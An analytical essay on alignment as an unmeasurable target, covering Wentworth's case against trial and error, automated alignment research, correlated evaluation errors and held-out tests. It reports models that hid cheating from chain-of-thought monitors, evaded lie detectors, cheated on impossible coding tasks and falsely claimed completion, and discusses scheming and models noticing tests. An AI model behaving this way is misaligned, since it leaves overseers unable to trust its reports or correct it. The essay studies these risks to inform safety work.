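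Gao and colleagues' gold-standard model has no such hidden error within the experiment, because its scores are the target by definition. But they chose it to represent human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that even those can fail to capture what people really care about. A reward model trained on people's judgements will reward an answer that persuades them without being true, and the people who check the reward model will also rate that answer highly. In the August study, Claude models invented the audit's scenarios and judged the responses, while other Claude models designed the training, so the two groups of models may have shared blind spots.

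Experimenters can check a reference measure against a better one, as Chen and colleagues did when they followed the held-out benchmark with an audit, but only until they reach the best measure available. These experiments therefore apply to an unmeasurable target only by analogy, to the extent that the best available measure relates to the target as the proxy related to the reference measure. No experiment of this design can test whether it does.

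## Goals that can never be checked directly

Developers may be unable to confirm in advance that a very capable AI system is aligned, just as engineers can't confirm a sea wall's strength until the worst storm comes. A weak system with bad aims does little damage, and its developers can retrain it. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to stop people from correcting it, so the only conclusive test would be to give it the opportunity to cause one and see what it does. Stopping optimisation when the target starts to fall won't help if the first visible fall is the catastrophe.

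Ordinary engineering relies on having more than one try. Suppose each new design has a 10% chance of working. Engineers who can try 20 designs and recognise one that works have an 88% chance of finding one. Their chance is 10% if their first failure is final, or if they can't tell which of the 20 designs work and have to pick one blindly.

### The argument that iteration will fail

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that trial and error will probably fail for advanced AI. It succeeds elsewhere because people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again, but they can't fix a fault that nobody sees.

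His next premise is that optimising for apparent success makes faults harder to see. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers for every change that reduces the number of error messages on the executive's dashboard. Programmers can earn the money by fixing bugs or by making the program fail without a message, and the dashboard looks the same either way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same structure, because a mistake costs the model reward only if the raters notice it. The model doesn't need to be cunning. People consistently overlook certain kinds of mistake, so training favours those kinds even in a weak model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post about which measures of good behaviour developers should use in training, acknowledges this danger but still favours using some of them. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes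 before it answers.)

Closer inspection helps only if the inspectors know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and nobody thinks to ask whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of widespread use to appear, and no laboratory test would have revealed it. People could ask an AI what to look for, but then they would have to check its answer. If one adviser told a medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder that a strange powder would explode, and another said that it gave visions of distant places, the lord couldn't tell who was right.

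The final premise is that a hidden fault in a sufficiently capable system could do irreversible harm. Companies have always given people reasons to hide problems, and Wentworth argues that humanity survived this because twentieth-century technology could not easily wipe out the species. He concludes that alignment researchers should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails, since companies will fix the faults their customers notice without researchers' help.

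### Fixing and hiding at the same time

A commenter objected that Wentworth had treated iteration as something that either works or fails. The commenter argued that training on human feedback may fix some problems and hide others. If alignment can be more or less difficult, a method that fixes more than it hides could determine whether alignment succeeds in cases of middling difficulty. Wentworth replied that such cases are rare. He is nearly certain that iteration will fail to align human-level AI, and thinks that if he is wrong, ordinary commercial iteration will almost certainly be enough. The commenter answered that if Wentworth is wrong that iteration will fail, research may do the most good in these middling cases, even if they are unlikely.

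Suppose a model has 100 faults, and people can see 80 of them. Training removes all 80 from view by curing 72 and disguising 8. The total falls from 100 to 28, but the number of hidden faults rises from 20 to 28. If people can guard against any fault they can see, the model is now more dangerous. But suppose some hidden faults have the same causes as visible ones, and training cures ten of them as well. That leaves 18 hidden faults, fewer than the original 20, so the model is safer. The net effect therefore depends on how many visible faults training disguises and how many hidden faults it cures.

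Experimenters could estimate both shares by planting faults in a model, telling the trainers about only some of them, and counting the faults that remain after training. Some existing experiments come close to this. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes one in which OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. However, the monitor couldn't see the model's actions, so hiding the cheating may have been easier than solving the tasks honestly.

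The research group FAR trained models with a lie detector. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, one common training method produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, the models lied less than 25% of the time. These results support the commenter, since the same kind of training mostly hid lies under some conditions and mostly reduced them under others. But the researchers could count the lies because they knew the truth. The results may differ when a model lies about things that nobody can check.

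Another contributor to the debate argues that people can partly control whether iteration works. Developers could make each new system only slightly more capable than the last, limit the damage a failure could do, and wait between steps until they understand the results. They would still have to extrapolate from each system to the next, but less far. Commercial and political competition also makes waiting difficult.

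### Research that is hard to grade

One plan for aligning AI systems that surpass people is to have AI agents do much of the research, with each generation helping to align the next and assess whether it is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could lead people to deploy a dangerous system even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

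Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though they can't easily define what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is also systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think that assessing a very capable system involves at least two of these: deciding what the results of tests on proxies imply about the system's alignment, and combining many pieces of evidence into one probability that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective.

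Human scientists make mistakes in such judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. Later experiments and theories corrected them, but alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an over-optimistic assessment if it leads to the release of a dangerous system. The plan also relies on a chain of assessments. If each has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that ten are all sound is about 60%.

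Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents doing research to be harder to catch than mistakes by people. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be beyond human understanding. Current models already misreport their work. According to developers' figures cited in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed such tasks in 29% of samples.

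### Why more evidence may not help

A natural response to unreliable judgements is to collect many and average them. This works well only if their errors are mostly unrelated. Let each of n scores have an error with variance σ², and let any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

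rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

Averaging more scores shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. For any positive r, the variance of the average therefore never falls below r times the variance of a single score. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a share of a single score's standard deviation.

| Number of scores | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
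| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

If the errors in the scores have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand scores give little more information than three independent ones. People can't estimate this correlation from the scores alone when the target is hidden, because ten judges who share a mistake can agree as closely as ten who are right.

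Shared errors distort probabilities in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same assumption about how such systems behave. Suppose scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and the assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. A non-scheming system gives a reassuring result 90% of the time. A scheming one does so 45% of the time if the assumption is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. Someone who applies the 10% chance to each paper separately, as if the papers were independent, concludes from ten reassuring results that the chance of scheming is about 0.25%. The correct figure is about 9%, because the assumption is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all of them, and no number of further papers that rest on it can bring the figure below that.

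Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share training data, a training process and parameters, so their errors are probably more correlated. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the correlations simpler, but someone would have to judge which papers are key.

### The case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reads the recent evidence more hopefully. He was worried in early 2025 because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were deceiving people and cheating on tests. But in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he reports that scores on Anthropic's best available measure, an automated audit like Petri, improved greatly within six months. One simple remedy, a modest set of new training material, nearly eliminated harmful actions that models took on their own initiative. Anthropic also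 removed some data that had made a model more likely to notice it was being tested. The model became less aware of tests and better behaved, which is evidence that it hadn't merely been behaving well for the auditors.

But Anthropic used the audit to guide its remedies, so the audit score was partly an optimised proxy. Such a score should also rise if Wentworth's argument is right. When a reader suggested that training might be treating only the symptoms, Leike agreed that the audit alone would be weak evidence, but pointed to fixed tests, studies of the models' internal workings, investigations by researchers, and millions of daily users. These sources probably share fewer errors than repeated audits would. But they all concern systems whose work people can still mostly read and understand, which Leike calls doing alignment "on easy mode". He considers the problem unsolved for systems whose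 actions people can't follow.

Leike argues that people can avoid having to solve that problem directly by building a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. They can check its work because alignment is their own field. If people could eventually have aligned a superintelligence, an equally able system can too. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. He suggests compensating for poor judgement by having agents try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the interesting ones several times. If the same model does the replications, they would repeat any error that its copies share. Leike accepts this concern, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to correct the errors they find.

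*Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes kinds of research by how their results can be evaluated. In some research, progress is measured by a number that anyone can check. Most ordinary science lacks such a number, but scientists can test their interpretations with new experiments, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In philosophy, forecasting and some alignment research, people can only think and argue, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher mostly requires experimental work, and that such a researcher could then help with the work that relies on argument. He recognises that judging whether the resulting system is safe also depends partly on argument.

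In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned. But early in 2024, he estimated a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training systems on long tasks that reward gaining resources and power. Nearly two years later, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, his view of that risk had hardly changed.

### Practising on problems with answers

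Anthropic proposes starting with versions of the problem that have a score, such as the task it gave its agents of training a strong model with a weak teacher. If the agents found methods that work across many subjects, developers could use them to train the agents on fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project, where people can give only imperfect guidance. Wen and colleagues think a general solution would make this possible, and that the main difficulty would then be designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. Anthropic also says that it chose an unusually suitable problem and that most alignment problems are less neat.

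The proposal assumes that a method that works where labels exist will also work where they don't. This could fail, as it did with one of the agents' methods, which made results worse on code because it relied on the strong model's own untrained predictions, and these were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. The researchers discovered this only because they had correct labels for the code. On a fuzzy task, the model might have seemed confident and they might not have noticed the problem.

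Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) argue in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that Bowkis and colleagues' concern applies to tasks where flawed human judgement decides what counts as success, whereas they fixed their own benchmarks in advance. This answers the concern well for failures such as deception in known test situations. It leaves open whether the benchmarks cover the failures that matter most in a more capable system, and Anthropic itself describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging". The two groups agree about more than their titles suggest, and disagree mainly about how far success on gradable problems will carry over to problems that can't be graded.

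### Measures kept out of training

When nobody can measure the target, developers can still keep some proxies out of training and use them as a final check. These proxies must be kept out because, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains, a system trained to satisfy a measure will probably satisfy it whether or not the system is aligned, so the measure is no longer informative.

The post illustrates this with an example by Matt MacDermott. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned system, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems but only 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train on the test and it is easy to cheat, nearly every system will pass, but only about 10% will be aligned. If they keep the test out of training and try another method whenever a system fails, aligned and misaligned systems will pass in equal numbers (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a system that passes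 has a 50% chance of being aligned. Passing a second test of the same quality, also kept out of training, would raise this to 90% if the two tests' errors were independent, but would leave it at 50% if their errors were always the same.

The 50% depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently, which is unlikely if the same people thought of them all. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that 20% of methods work, or so hard that none do. On average, 10% of methods still work, but developers who keep trying will eventually get a pass even if no method works. The first system to pass then has only a 35% chance of being aligned. If ten systems failed before it, the chance is 19%, because a long run of failures is evidence that alignment is hard.

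Reserving a good test isn't always best, though. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system is aligned after it passes equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how many times more often aligned systems pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test pushes that multiplier towards 1, but may also increase the share of systems that are aligned. If training made the test useless as a check but raised the share from 10% to 60%, the result would still be better than the 50% from reserving the test. If the share rose only to 30%, reserving the test would be better. Developers who can't measure alignment have to estimate this effect from experiments on other systems.

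A sensible compromise is to train on some measures and test with others that are likely to fail in different ways. For example, developers might train against a fixed probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and then build a new probe for the final check. If they rebuilt the probe repeatedly during training, the model might learn to represent deception in ways that no probe can find.

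Because the target can't be measured directly, this approach assumes that misaligned systems which satisfy the training measures will mostly fail the reserved ones. The assumption does not hold if both sets of measures have the same blind spots, if the system recognises the final check, or if developers respond to each failure by adjusting the training until the system passes. One commenter suggested testing for shared blind spots by taking models with known faults, training them against one detection method, and measuring how much worse the other methods become at finding the faults that remain. This test covers only the kinds of fault that someone has thought to plant.

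### From checkable cases to uncheckable ones

Suppose a flood barrier has 3,000 welds that inspectors can reach and a million that will be buried. If all 3,000 are sound, the inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand welds made the same way are faulty. They can apply this result to the buried welds only if the welder made them the same way. A welder who knew which welds nobody would inspect might have rushed them.

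People who train a system on tasks they can grade, and then trust it on tasks they can't, assume that its skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to check. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the results of flawed tests. Nobody can directly measure how well its skill carries over to designing experiments without being able to grade those experiments.

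One proposal is to study how skills carry over from easy tasks to hard ones when someone else knows the answers. Non-experts could supervise an agent on work that experts can grade, or agents could tackle research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. If training on easy tasks repeatedly led to good work on the hard ones, it would be more reasonable to trust the same approach on tasks that nobody can check. But somebody could check every case in such a study, and the work of very capable systems may differ from these cases in ways that matter.

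Carlsmith compares this with trusting a colleague. When we judge researchers, we often have good reason, beyond their papers, to believe they are trying to do good work. For an AI system, similar evidence would come from experiments on its behaviour and from studying its internal workings. A system that deliberately misled people could distort both, so detecting such deception is especially important here.

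### Breaking a judgement into parts

Someone who can't judge a long argument may be able to judge each of its steps. Several proposals for supervising capable AI systems use this idea. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer until they reach a single disputed point that a person can settle.

This replaces the missing measurement with the assumptions that people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole and that they know how the parts combine. Carlsmith doubts the first assumption for very difficult work. A large team of people without training in physics probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, however finely the task was divided. He expects the method to work better for research at the level of top human experts, which is all Leike's plan requires at first.

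Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on how the parts combine. In a deductive proof, one false step invalidates the proof. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and knowing each one doesn't determine the probability of the whole. Suppose a system is safe only if ten claims are all true, and people correctly judge each claim to be 90% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 35%. If the claims are always either all true or all false, it is 90%. If exactly one claim is always false but nobody knows which, it is zero. Checking each claim more carefully wouldn't narrow this range, because the missing information is about how the claims depend on one another.

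### Theory in place of observation

The engineers of the sea wall can use theory and measurements of small waves to estimate the force of a storm they can't produce. If the force on the wall grows with the square of the wave's height, a 10-metre wave pushes 25 times as hard as a 2-metre one, and they can test a section of the wall with a machine that pushes that hard. But this works only if the law holds at heights they have never observed. If it changes above 5 metres, perhaps because waves start breaking over the top, measurements of 2-metre waves won't reveal it.

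Guarantees for proxies that limit the angle between two gradients, or assume a known correlation, use a fact about how the proxy and target are linked to limit what can go wrong, but somebody has to supply that fact. Nobody yet has a theory that could reliably establish it for advanced AI. Bowkis and colleagues want a theory of how training carries over to new situations, detailed enough to predict a system's behaviour on tasks that nobody can grade. Researchers could build a track record for such a theory by using it to predict each new model's behaviour before testing the model. Without such predictions, they could evaluate the theory only by argument, which Carlsmith considers the least reliable method.

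Even a long record of success wouldn't prove that a proxy matches its goal. Newton's law of gravity accurately described the motions of most of the planets but was slightly wrong about Mercury, which orbits closest to the Sun, where gravity is strongest. Astronomers first looked for an undiscovered planet to explain the difference, which Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained. The error in Mercury's predicted position did no harm, so astronomers had time to pursue the wrong explanation first.
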